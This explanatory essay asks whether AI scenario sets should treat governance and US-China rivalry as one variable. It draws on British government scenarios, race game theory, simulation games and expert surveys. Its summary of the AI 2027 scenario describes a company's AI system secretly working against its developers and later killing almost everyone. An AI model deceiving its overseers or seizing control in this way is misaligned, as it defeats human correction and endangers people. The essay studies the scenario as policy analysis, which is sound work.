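# Governance strength and great-power relations as variables in AI scenarios

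## Scenario axes and the three variables they mix

Scenario planning is a way to prepare for a future that nobody can forecast well. Planners write several short accounts of how the world might look in a given year, then ask whether a proposed law, budget or strategy would still work in each. Governments and research institutes now write such accounts about advanced artificial intelligence. Many of them vary how well states govern the technology and how the United States and China treat each other, often using a single scale with a name like "governance" or "cooperation" to cover both. Whether one scale is enough depends partly on how people build scenarios.

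### How planners build scenarios

A scenario is a structured account of one plausible future, used to test plans rather than to make predictions. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), by the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), distinguishes scenarios from ordinary risk analysis, in which analysts can put probabilities on known outcomes and refine them with more data. Scenarios are for cases where planners do not know even the range of outcomes. GO-Science puts no likelihood on any of its scenarios and expects the real future to contain pieces of several.

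Scenario building starts with a long list of factors that might shape the future. Workshop participants judge how much each factor matters and how hard it is to foresee. Factors that matter a great deal but are fairly predictable go into the background of every scenario. A factor that is both important and hard to foresee is a critical uncertainty. The scenario builders then turn each critical uncertainty into an axis, a scale between two extreme outcomes. For example, "Who will control the most advanced AI?" becomes a scale from a few large companies to many small developers and open projects.

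An axis measures the outcome, not its uncertainty. In *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), a Global Government Forum news report for civil servants, Jack Aldane described the axes as running from the least to the most unpredictable outcome. But both ends of an axis are supposed to be open possibilities. If one end were much more predictable than the other, the factor would arguably not be a critical uncertainty.

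The simplest way to turn axes into scenarios is to cross two of them. Suppose one axis runs from weak to strong government control of AI developers, and the other from hostile to friendly relations between Washington and Beijing. Crossing them gives a two-by-two matrix, and the builder writes a story for each of the four corners, such as strong control with hostile relations. GO-Science's worksheet *Scenarios* instructs facilitators to start from at least ten critical uncertainties and have groups restate each one as a continuum between two opposite outcomes before they build the matrix. Four scenarios are easy to remember, but everything else, such as how fast the models improve, must either stay fixed or follow from the corner.

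GO-Science's *The new Futures Toolkit is here!* (2023) announced two alternatives to this method. One of them, general morphological analysis, handles more variables at once. The analyst lists the variables, gives each a short set of possible values, and checks whether each pair of values could hold in the same world. If a pair could not, the analyst removes every combination that contains it. The scenarios come from the remaining combinations.

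In a simple hypothetical case, states can or cannot enforce rules on their own AI developers, they have or lack a working treaty that limits what developers build, and the United States and China are on good or bad terms. That makes eight combinations. An analyst might rule out a working treaty between states that cannot enforce rules at home, since nobody could carry it out, which leaves six. Another might keep all eight, arguing that governments quite regularly sign treaties they cannot enforce and that such treaties still have some effect. The method leaves this judgement to the analyst but requires them to state it for each pair of values, so that colleagues can disagree with it.

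With only a few variables, the method saves no labour. Five axes with two ends each give 32 combinations but 40 pairs of outcomes to check, though a pair is much easier to think about than a whole world. Six variables with five values each would give 15,625 combinations but only 375 pairs.

### What "governance" covers

The word "governance" in AI scenarios tends to cover three variables, which can take different values in the same world.

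Domestic regulatory capacity is a state's ability to learn what AI developers do, set rules for them and enforce those rules. The European Union, which for this purpose acts much like a state, tries to exercise this capacity through the AI Act, a law that regulates AI systems according to their risk. Its capacity also depends on whether its officials can find out what developers are doing and penalize those that don't comply.

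International coordination means states adjusting their AI policies to one another through shared standards, notification, treaties or joint bodies. In the Hiroshima AI process, a modest example, the G7 group of rich democracies called for global standards on AI while leaving room for national differences.

Great-power relations are the relations between the leading AI powers, in practice the United States and China, and range from cooperation to war. US restrictions since 2022 on selling advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers fall under this variable because they neither regulate American AI developers nor involve coordination with China.

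The three variables need not move together. A government could inspect its own developers closely and share nothing with other countries. Allies could agree on common safety tests during an arms race with a third country. Even enemies coordinate a little, as Washington and Moscow did when they set up a hotline in 1963, decades before the Cold War ended.

### The British scenario sets of 2023 and 2026

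GO-Science has built two sets of AI scenarios that show how careful work can mix the variables. It made the first set quickly, for the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted in November 2023, and published it as *AI 2030 Scenarios* in April 2025. More than 70 experts contributed. The team grouped 27 smaller uncertainties into five critical ones: the capability of AI systems; their ownership, access and constraints; their safety; the level and distribution of their use; and the geopolitical context. It gave each of the five an axis with two extreme outcomes for 2030, which made 32 combinations. Morphological analysis cut these to 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and interesting. GO-Science conceded that the two-ended axes were an "unrealistically binary simplification", needed to keep the number manageable, and it put the detail back when it wrote the stories and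 scored each one from 1 to 5.

At the high end of the 2023 cooperation axis, countries share resources and align their regulations, and there is less conflict and supply chain disruption. At the low end, the reverse is true. The axis therefore already combined coordination with the general level of conflict. The only aspect of regulation it included was whether countries regulate alike, so two governments that both abolished their AI rules would count as fully aligned.

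The supporting evidence mixes the variables in the same way. Under international cooperation, GO-Science listed both a recommendation on AI ethics that all 193 UNESCO member states adopted and the White House's AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles for one country. It also listed the EU's AI Act. Including the Act is easier to defend because it binds many countries, but for a developer who sells in Europe, the Act works as domestic law.

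The second set came out on 15 June 2026 with six critical uncertainties: capability, distribution and model access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. The number rose to six because peer reviewers prompted GO-Science to split "adoption", which had combined how widely people use AI with what AI does to jobs. GO-Science did not split the cooperation axis, although a similar objection applies there. The second set again has five scenarios. Four revise scenarios from the first set, and the fifth, Augmented Growth, is new.

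At 1 on the new "Global cooperation" axis, rivalry to develop the most powerful and militarised AI drives international fragmentation and conflict, and AI supply chains are disrupted. At 5, strategic competition and the militarisation of AI persist, "but nations agree on shared AI governance standards", and supply chains are relatively stable. Rivalry is therefore present at both ends, which differ in how much damage it does and whether common standards exist alongside it. The top of the scale is modest because GO-Science defines the ends as the limits of what is plausible by 2030, not as absolute extremes. It gives worldwide support for industry safety standards as an example of a shock, something that planners do not expect but might want to prepare for.

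The scores for cooperation are below, with those for capability and security for comparison.

| Scenario | Capability | Security | Global cooperation | What the cooperation score describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 4 | 3 | Competition and trade controls continue; good cyber defences prevent serious escalation |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 2 | 2 | American and Chinese spheres of influence; conflict in East Asia; Western rules carry little weight over Chinese systems |
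| Augmented Growth | 3 | 5 | 5 | Allies share safety standards; wider international baselines get only partial compliance |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 4 | 1 | Countries outside the core depend on foreign AI, and access can depend on political alignment |
| Take-Off | 5 | 1 | 1 | An arms race as tense as the Cold War, with rival blocs and a risk of miscalculation |

Transformation Economy and Take-Off both score 1, but they describe very different worlds. In Transformation Economy, a few technology ecosystems hold the advanced systems, and countries such as the UK depend on them and have lost bargaining power. In Take-Off, the danger is that the great powers might blunder into a war. A British plan to negotiate a treaty on dangerous AI systems would probably fail in both worlds, in Transformation Economy because Britain has little to offer, and in Take-Off because the powers that matter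 think restraint means defeat. A planner would want to respond differently to these problems, but the score does not distinguish them.

The higher scores have a similar problem. Augmented Growth gets its 5 mainly for coordination among allies, including the EU and the Five Eyes countries (the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US). Strategic rivalry continues throughout, as does suspicion that some nations are subverting the rules. Slow Burn gets a 3 with no mention of shared standards, apparently because there is no escalation. So the scale mostly measures tension in Slow Burn, coordination in Augmented Growth and dependence in Transformation Economy.

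Neither set has an axis for domestic regulation, partly by design. Both sets leave out any intervention by the UK government, an approach GO-Science called "policy off" in the first set, because officials are meant to use the scenarios to test British policies. A scenario that already included a successful British AI law would not help them decide whether to pass one.

This is a good reason, but it covers only British policy. To a planner in London, how the US, China and the EU treat their own AI companies is as external as the pace of technical progress, and about as hard to foresee. GO-Science recognises that these policies matter. It lists the American shift from prioritising safety to a "growth-first" approach among the changes that called for new scenarios, though it classes that shift as geopolitics. It also concludes that outcomes depend on "governance, incentives and institutional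 capacity".

The stories also describe state control over developers, mostly under "Distribution and model access". In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, the US government uses a range of policy levers to steer the leading AI companies without owning them. In Take-Off, those companies have merged into a public-private partnership that controls access to the best systems, and China has nationalised its AI sector. Take-Off therefore has both the tightest state control and the least secure AI in the set, a combination the scores alone don't show.

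The omission may be defensible, because a general-purpose set cannot have an axis for everything and departments can add what they need, as at least one has. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 set, it took high capability as given and reinterpreted the remaining uncertainties. "Security" became the question of whether governance frameworks can manage risk without constraining competitiveness. "Global cooperation" became whether the UK builds or buys its AI, and how much say it has over international standards. This is only one case, and GO-Science encourages such adaptation, but the department did bring back something close to regulatory capacity once it had its own decisions to consider.

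### Where scenario builders disagree

Scenario builders disagree about how many variables a set should have. Each added two-ended axis doubles the number of possible worlds, and readers will not absorb 32 stories, or even 13. But with too few axes, different worlds get the same score, as with the two scenarios at 1. Builders also disagree about which variables to include. Some treat race versus cooperation between the United States and China as the main question, while others think governance and rivalry involve several dimensions that each need an axis. The answer probably depends on who will use the scenarios to plan, since a regulator in Washington cannot treat American regulation as outside its control.

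The hardest disagreement is over how the variables move together. GO-Science says in its glossary that axes should be independent, but describes in an annex how its own are not. Low cooperation is likely to mean confusion over safety standards and a race that encourages disregard for security. But low security might also mobilise cooperation, as in the Augmented Growth scenario, where earlier accidents and misuse bring governments together. Very capable AI could push states into an arms race or frighten them into talks. For the first set of scenarios, the experts judged high capability most coherent with low cooperation, among other outcomes, and both scenarios with a capability score of 5 have a cooperation score of 1 or 2. This pattern is not evidence about the world, because the builders chose the scenarios partly for contrast and removed whatever looked incoherent to them.

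If hostility between Washington and Beijing reliably weakened regulation in both capitals, combining regulation and rivalry on a single axis would lose very little. But if a government can tighten its rules during a race, or let them lapse when relations are good, a single axis leaves out scenarios that planners should test their plans against.

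## The view that race versus cooperation is the main question

The argument that race versus cooperation is the main question begins with how caution slows AI development. Testing a powerful AI system, securing it against theft and checking that it does what its developers want all take time, staff and computing power that could have gone into a better system. A government can accept slower progress if nobody is close behind its companies. If a rival state is close behind and won't slow down, the government loses its lead and may be no safer, because the rival could build an equally dangerous system a few months later. The rival's officials reason the same way.

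In a race, each power gives up some safety or regulation to be first. A country then keeps a strict domestic law only until the law starts to weaken its position, and a treaty holds until one side thinks it can cheat. Scenario builders who accept this don't need separate variables for domestic regulation and international coordination, since both mostly depend on whether the powers race or cooperate.

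### How enmity turns into risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the argument as a simple mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest-scoring team builds its AI first.

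The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster. The other teams' safety levels don't affect this probability directly, because those teams never finish.

A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a losing team gets 1 minus the enmity between teams, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is the same for every pair. At an enmity of 0, teams don't mind who wins, while at 1, a rival's success is as bad to them as a disaster.

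Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team can do better by changing only its own. Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability. The runner-up can overtake the leader only if it cuts its safety below the leader's by more than the leader's advantage in capability (the lead). Write s for the leader's safety level and e for enmity. By overtaking, the runner-up can expect almost s − lead. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, and the runner-up gets 1 − e when that happens, so it can expect s × (1 − e). Overtaking is worthwhile if

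s − lead > s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s > lead ÷ e.

The leader therefore wins with a safety level of lead ÷ enmity, or 1 if the division gives more than 1. If it tried to be any safer, the runner-up would have a reason to overtake it. With a lead of 0.2, the results are:

| Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

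In the middle row, the runner-up could overtake with a safety level just under 0.3, which would be worth about 0.3 to it. Staying behind is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so it gains nothing by overtaking. The table illustrates the single-axis view. Technology and law are the same in all three rows, and the risk falls from 80% to zero because the teams mind losing less.

But the lead matters as much as the enmity. Suppose a government restricts chip sales to its rival, and this doubles its developers' lead from 0.2 to 0.4 but also doubles enmity from 0.4 to 0.8. The leader's safety level stays at 0.5. Such a policy makes the world safer only if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity, and an axis from race to cooperation leaves out the lead.

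Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know no team's capability, including their own. The last case is plausible because a laboratory can know how many researchers it has without knowing how hard AI is to build. The chances of disaster below come from their formulas with the maximum capability set to 2, so that capability varies twice as much as safety.

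| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity never makes things safer, as the single-axis view predicts. However, five moderately hostile teams are slightly more dangerous than two teams that hate each other as much as the model allows, even when everyone's capability is public. One reason is that a team's corner-cutting only causes a disaster if that team wins, and in a crowded field each team probably won't, so cutting corners looks cheap. (There is an exception. If teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, extra teams reduce the risk, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team rarely wins against many others.)

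Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. A government could do this at home, through competition law or licensing, without changing its relations with the other power. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result for firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that could replace human thinking in most or all economically and militarily important work. When there are more than a critical number of firms, they race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. Consolidation and regulation of resources are among the policies that can help, at least in some environments. So even within the theory of races, the structure of a country's AI industry accounts for some of what the single-axis view attributes to rivalry.

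Knowing rivals' capabilities mostly makes a race more dangerous, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to end one by opening laboratories to inspection. A team that learns its rival is just behind has a new reason to cut corners. But when enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. Transparency might therefore help when governments are already on fair terms and do harm when they are enemies.

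### Whether two rivals can agree to slow down

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of RAND, an American research organisation, examine when two countries would choose restraint. Each country in their model develops AGI either at a baseline pace or at a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that gets there first receives a large benefit and the other a smaller one. If either country accelerates, both suffer a shared harm, which represents such things as accidents, misuse and war. Enmity is an input to the model, and the countries cannot negotiate.

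Suppose, using invented numbers, that arriving first is worth 10, arriving second is worth 2, and a country that accelerates alone has a 75% chance of being first. If both countries hold back, each can expect 6. If only one accelerates, it can expect 8 and the other 4, each minus the shared loss from acceleration. If both accelerate, each can expect 6 minus that loss.

With a shared loss of 1, accelerating is better whatever the other country does. It gives 7 instead of 6 against a cautious rival and 5 instead of 3 against a fast one. Both countries therefore accelerate and get 5 each, although each would get 6 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to hold back is worth little because each side gains by breaking it.

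With a shared cost of 3, a country does better by holding back if its rival holds back (6 instead of 5), but still does better by accelerating if its rival accelerates (3 instead of 1). Game theorists call this a coordination game. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and which one happens depends on what each country expects the other to do. Holding back becomes the better response to a rival that holds back once the shared cost exceeds the gain from accelerating alone, which is 2 with these numbers.

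Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think that states face a trust dilemma. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that the same assumptions imply that a race could bring great-power war or loss of control over the AI. If so, states that understand the stakes have a reason to cooperate.

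But if a country is sure that its rival will accelerate, it faces the shared risk of catastrophe whatever it does, so the severity of the catastrophe gives it no reason to hold back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which waiting does nothing to reduce the chance of a catastrophe. In that model, the point at which a country deploys AGI doesn't depend on how bad the catastrophe would be, so two governments could agree entirely about the danger and still race.

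*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also a RAND paper, reaches a more hopeful result, but only at the end of a series of games between the United States and China. In the first game, mutual cooperation gives the most economic growth, yet the equilibrium is for each country to sabotage the other. Root then adds AGI-enabled "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes, and each addition makes competition and instability worse. Cooperation on nonproliferation becomes possible only once the games include existential and systemic risks that build up over time from misuse, misaligned AI or the spread of the technology.

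Root and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* seem to disagree about whether a shared danger can stop a race. The answer probably depends on whether one side's restraint makes the world safer. If a single careless deployment decides the outcome, a country gains nothing by being careful. But if the danger grows with each new system and each theft, one side's restraint reduces it, which gives the two sides something to bargain over.

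Repeated play also makes things worse in Root's series but can help in the 2025 RAND model. In the RAND model, by Abraham and colleagues, two countries repeatedly choose whether to cooperate, until AGI arrives. Cooperation is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime, because a country that cheats then has more to lose. Cooperation gets harder as AGI seems nearer. If so, the best time for an agreement is before anyone is close, which is also when governments feel the least need for one. Governments would also need ways to verify what the other side is doing, because they can't punish cheating they can't see.

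These models offer only limited support for a single axis because they assume a trade-off between speed and safety. Abraham and colleagues define acceleration as the faster path that neglects risk, so a country in their model can't move fast under strict safety rules or move slowly under none. Armstrong and colleagues likewise subtract safety from capability by definition. The models are very useful for showing what follows if rivalry and caution trade off against each other, but they don't measure how steep the trade-off is for real governments.

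Not everyone agrees that racing is worse than cooperation, either. In "Racing Toward Clarity", Sarah Kreps argues that faster AGI development could make relations between the powers more stable. The paper appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), published by Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

### What players did in 43 simulated races

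Simulation games are one way to check whether people behave as the models predict. In Intelligence Rising, four teams play two governments and two technology companies, for example the United States, China, Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn covers about two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, described in its own words, and divides its research effort among AI projects. Teams commit to their choices without seeing the others' and can keep some of their own secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. At the end, a dice roll usually determines whether the most advanced AI is safe.

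*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reviews 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. It describes the frequency of races in words rather than counts. When all research was public, companies almost always ended up racing each other. In most games, states raced through companies by funding them, buying from them or partnering with them. States raced each other directly in a large minority of games, which often required nationalising companies.

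Agreements to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly were rare, and when players made one, at least one team with significant research resources usually broke it. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI the option to wait because of safety concerns. No team took it, although many players were familiar with AI risk from their backgrounds and some had spent the game urging others to be careful.

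The games that went well usually involved coordination between states or a pause before AI reached the most advanced level, which fits the single-axis view. But in some games, weak domestic regulation led to an international crisis, rather than the reverse. When neither government did much about AI, American companies tended to pull ahead and neglect safety, and this sometimes provoked a violent Chinese response.

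The 43 games are weaker evidence than they might seem. The designers built the game to resemble a race in which companies would run ahead unless governments acted early. When players signed a treaty, the facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it wanted to defect, which is a reasonable way to represent temptation but also reminds players that they can cheat. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also left out the games that used a "Policy Tree", a mechanic added in 2023 and based on newer AI governance research. In the games they did review, government players often struggled to think of effective policies. Perhaps real officials would too, but a version with more governance built in might have produced less racing.

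The players and observers were also a narrow group. Participants came mostly from Europe and North America, so the Chinese government in a game typically reflected how a few Westerners thought it would behave. They tended to play it as at least as careful about safety as the American government. The three facilitators whose recollections form the data had helped to design the game and co-wrote the paper, and they had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge much of this. The games are weaker evidence of how likely a race is than of how hard well-informed people find it to stop one once they believe they are in it.

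### Two scenario sets that use the frame

AI 2027, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is probably the best-known story about an AI race. Its two endings, "race" and "slowdown", depend on a decision about one AI system, although their names suggest a choice between rivalry and cooperation. Researchers at a fictional American company find signs that their newest system is working against them, while a Chinese competitor is only months behind. A committee of company leaders and US officials must decide whether to keep using the system.

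In the race ending, the committee decides to continue, and the AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the slowdown ending, it restricts the system, brings in outside experts, concentrates American computing power in one project and builds safer successors. China is still racing when the committee decides, and the two countries reach a deal only later. So the endings split over a decision by Americans about an American developer, while the rivalry is intense in both.

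The two endings share the same rival and the same lead at the moment of choice. A scale that measured only relations between Washington and Beijing would therefore give both the same score at that point, although one ends in extinction. A defender of the single axis could reply that fear of China makes the committee's choice hard, and that its members can slow down only because their lead gives them time. Both points are fair, and the formula of lead divided by enmity would suggest the second, but they apply equally to both endings.

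The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, has five scenarios, including "Arms Race" and "Diplomacy". But the two main variables in CFG's *The future of AI* are whether AI research done by AI brings rapid progress or progress levels off, and whether one dominant actor or several competing ones control advanced development.

Nine yes-or-no questions underlie these two variables, and CFG chose them to be as causally independent as possible. One question is about rivalry, and the answer is yes if the American and Chinese governments have both launched very large projects, such as investments of over $10 billion, to gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI. Another is about cooperation, and the answer is yes if at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have a binding agreement that restricts the most powerful models. None of the nine is about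 whether a government can enforce rules on its own developers. CFG used morphological analysis, as GO-Science did, to narrow down the 512 possible combinations of answers. It also dropped some plausible combinations that it thought were less useful to policymakers.

CFG excluded scenarios that combine an arms race with AI that can't speed up the whole process of AI research at least threefold, reasoning that governments wouldn't otherwise treat AI as such a high security priority. In the "Plateau" scenario, where progress stalls, the US and China remain in a trade war and relations stay tense, but talk of an AI arms race fades because analysts no longer expect a decisive military advantage. Great powers can therefore be hostile without racing, and whether they race depends largely on what the technology can do.

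The exclusion is questionable, because governments can race for something they merely expect to be powerful. Arguably, a race only requires enough officials to believe that a decisive advantage is coming and that the other side is pursuing it.

### Whether talk of a race creates one

Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that the language of an AI race could be dangerous even if no race was under way. Leaders who think they are in a race have a reason to cut corners, and so do foreign leaders who hear them say so. In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh applied this warning to the claim that China was sprinting towards superintelligence, and argued that the evidence for the claim was thin.

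The RAND coordination game shows how predicting a race could help cause one. With a shared cost of 3, both countries would rather hold back together. But if American speeches convince Beijing that the US is about to accelerate, Beijing's best reply is to accelerate too, which leads to the race the Americans had predicted.

Talk can also change the game. If it convinces officials that arriving first is worth 30 instead of 10, the gain from accelerating alone rises from 2 to 7, which is more than the shared loss of 3. Restraint was stable before, but the situation becomes a prisoner's dilemma even though the technology has not changed.

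Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the main reply in 2024. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the passage as the usual answer to calls for a halt. Aschenbrenner calls hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful", arguing that if both governments took AI seriously enough to worry about its safety, they would also realise that economic and military predominance was at stake. In the terms of the RAND model, this would mean that the shared cost and the prize for arriving first rise together, and that better understanding of the danger wouldn't bring the two sides closer to restraint. Abraham and colleagues treat the cost and the prize as independent, and say that linking them could change what countries choose.

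The United States and China do compete over AI. Successive American administrations have restricted chip exports and investment, and China has its own programmes. Critics of race talk can accept this, because countries can compete hard over chips and markets without giving up safety to be first. But Aschenbrenner's argument doesn't require that Chinese leaders are already racing, only that they would start once they saw what AGI could do. So even if China is not racing today, we can't infer much about what it would do then.

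## The view that governance and rivalry are several dimensions

In October 2023 the American government tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China and ordered American companies to report their largest training runs, the long computations that produce AI models. A new administration revoked the reporting order in January 2025. The rules for American developers became stricter and then looser while Washington and Beijing remained rivals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) discusses the chip limits and the reporting order as separate policy instruments. Scenario builders who want separate variables for governance and rivalry can start from cases like this.

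Governance and rivalry also vary separately in other ways. In May 1972 Richard Nixon signed agreements in Moscow that limited missile defences and long-range missiles, less than three weeks after he ordered the mining of harbours in North Vietnam, which the Soviet Union was arming. Friendly governments can fail to keep an arrangement that both want. The EU's highest court struck down two successive arrangements for moving personal data to the United States, in 2015 and 2020, because it found that American law protected Europeans too little. A state can also regulate strictly at home without a treaty or another government's consent, as China does by making companies register public chatbots with the authorities.

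Someone who prefers a single axis can reply that these are exceptions. Whether rivalry usually weakens domestic rules is an empirical question, and there is separate evidence on it.

A second argument for separate variables is that different people control them. A legislature can pass a law on AI developers without asking anyone abroad, but an international agreement needs at least one foreign government. Relations between Washington and Beijing depend on many things that have little to do with AI, such as Taiwan. So even if the three had always moved together, a government that deliberately changed one would have no guarantee that the others would follow.

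### A study with fourteen dimensions

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, split the future much more finely. The paper, by researchers connected with the US National Intelligence University, appeared in the journal *Futures* in 2023. It uses general morphological analysis, with 14 dimensions in three groups:

- **Technology:** how capable and general AI becomes, how widely it spreads, how fast the transition is, which technical approach succeeds, what accelerates progress, and when advanced AI arrives.
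- **Society and risk:** race dynamics, the dominant type of risk, and the main technical safety problem.
- **Control:** safety techniques, what kind of organisation develops advanced AI, in which region, international governance, and corporate governance.

Each dimension has three or four possible states, which makes about 15 million combinations. Three of the dimensions bear directly on governance and rivalry.

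Kilian and colleagues asked people to rate how likely each state was and how much impact it would have on society and security. They approached universities, AI companies (including OpenAI and DeepMind), defence and intelligence analysts, and AI alignment forums. They received 79 responses on likelihood but only 42 on impact, because many technical experts found the impact questions too speculative. The average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

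| Dimension | State | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race dynamics | Cooperation between companies and governments | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| | Isolation: protectionism and separate standards | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| | Monopolisation by technology companies | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| | AI arms race between countries | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| International governance | Weak | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| | Moderate: accepted norms and safety standards | 0.49 | 0.34 |
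| | Strong: treaties, inspections, an international body | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Corporate governance | Companies coordinate less on safety | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| | Companies coordinate more | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| | Companies agree on common outside standards | 0.49 | 0.12 |

An arms race received the second-highest impact rating of any state in the study, after a sudden jump to superhuman AI. A higher rating means a more disruptive outcome.

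The likelihood column gives slight evidence that governance and rivalry are separate variables. If an arms race always brought weak international governance, weak governance would have to be at least as likely as an arms race. But respondents rated an arms race at 0.67 and weak governance at 0.44, so they apparently thought that countries could race while international norms held up or even improved. This inference is limited because the ratings don't behave like probabilities. The ratings for the four race states add up to 2.16, while the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can't add up to more than 1. Respondents rated each state on its own, and Kilian and colleagues acknowledge that not all of the states exclude each other.

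The dimensions are also not fully separate. The definition of weak international governance names race dynamics as a possible cause, and domestic control appears only in the definitions of race dynamics, where an arms race includes governments taking control of research and monopolisation includes companies growing beyond the reach of governments. No dimension covers how well a state regulates its own developers, since corporate governance is about what companies agree among themselves. The scheme therefore has no place for a strict national regulator in a calm world, which is roughly what many European officials would like.

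One result seems to favour the single axis. Kilian and colleagues treated the states as a network and used software to find groups within it. An arms race, weak international governance and reduced corporate coordination fell into one group, while cooperation and strong governance fell into the other. However, respondents rated the states separately and were not asked whether an arms race would go together with weak governance. The software used averages of those ratings, so it probably grouped states that people considered about equally alarming.

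Kilian and colleagues first posted the paper on 6 November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The newest systems it discusses are models such as Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Gato. Respondents thought advanced AI would most likely take 20 to 40 years, and they rated it more likely to come from a hybrid of current and new methods than from current methods alone. These technical judgements are now outdated, and a scenario builder should replace them. The judgements about rivalry have held up better, at least in that a larger and more recent group of experts also ranks competition among the most serious risks.

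### Competition and governance failure in a 2026 expert survey

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi survey of 272 experts, held in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and could revise their own. They rated 24 risks, with "competitive dynamics" and "governance failure" as separate entries. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

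The experts estimated that, if organisations and governments carry on as they do now, competitive dynamics have a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm and governance failure has about a 14% chance. The two estimates are practically equal, since the 95% interval for competitive dynamics, 12.0% to 21.6%, includes the estimate for governance failure. Competitive dynamics also tied for the highest average severity of all 24 risks.

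The study is weak evidence that governance and rivalry are independent. Saeri and colleagues took their list of 24 risks from an existing catalogue, so the experts didn't choose to separate the two. "Competitive dynamics" covers companies as well as states, and "governance failure" doesn't distinguish a missing national law from a missing treaty. Saeri and colleagues also point out that specialists in AI risk may worry more than other experts.

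A second, more informative set of ratings assumed that organisations and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Under that assumption, the experts' estimated chance of catastrophic harm from competitive dynamics fell from 17% to 7%, one of the largest drops in the study. The chance of such harm from power centralisation started slightly higher and fell only to 11%. On the single-axis view, rivalry shapes regulation, but these experts seem to think that regulation also shapes rivalry, and that fairly ordinary measures could make competition much less dangerous. The survey didn't specify any measures, though, so the experts may have pictured quite different ones.

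Saeri and colleagues warn that governance and rivalry are linked, because competition puts developers who take precautions at a disadvantage and gives them a reason to press governments for weaker rules. The experts held developers and governments most responsible for AI safety, so competition could weaken both safeguards at once, even though each is supposed to make up for the other's failures. But the remedies remain distinct. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, lists rules with enforcement and international coordination on cross-border risks as separate implications.

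### How policy proposals divide the matter

People who design policies for advanced AI have to say who would do what, which tends to make them separate the variables. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes four institutions, modelled partly on those for nuclear energy.

The first is domestic regulation, under which companies would notify their government before the largest training runs, report on security and data centres, and share safety tests. Later, companies might need regulators' approval for a training run or a release. The second, an International AI Agency, would harmonise the national regimes and check that they work, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites. The third is a Secure Chips Agreement, under which only countries with a regime certified by the agency could import the most advanced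 AI chips. The fourth is a joint project in which the United States, its allies and companies would train frontier systems together.

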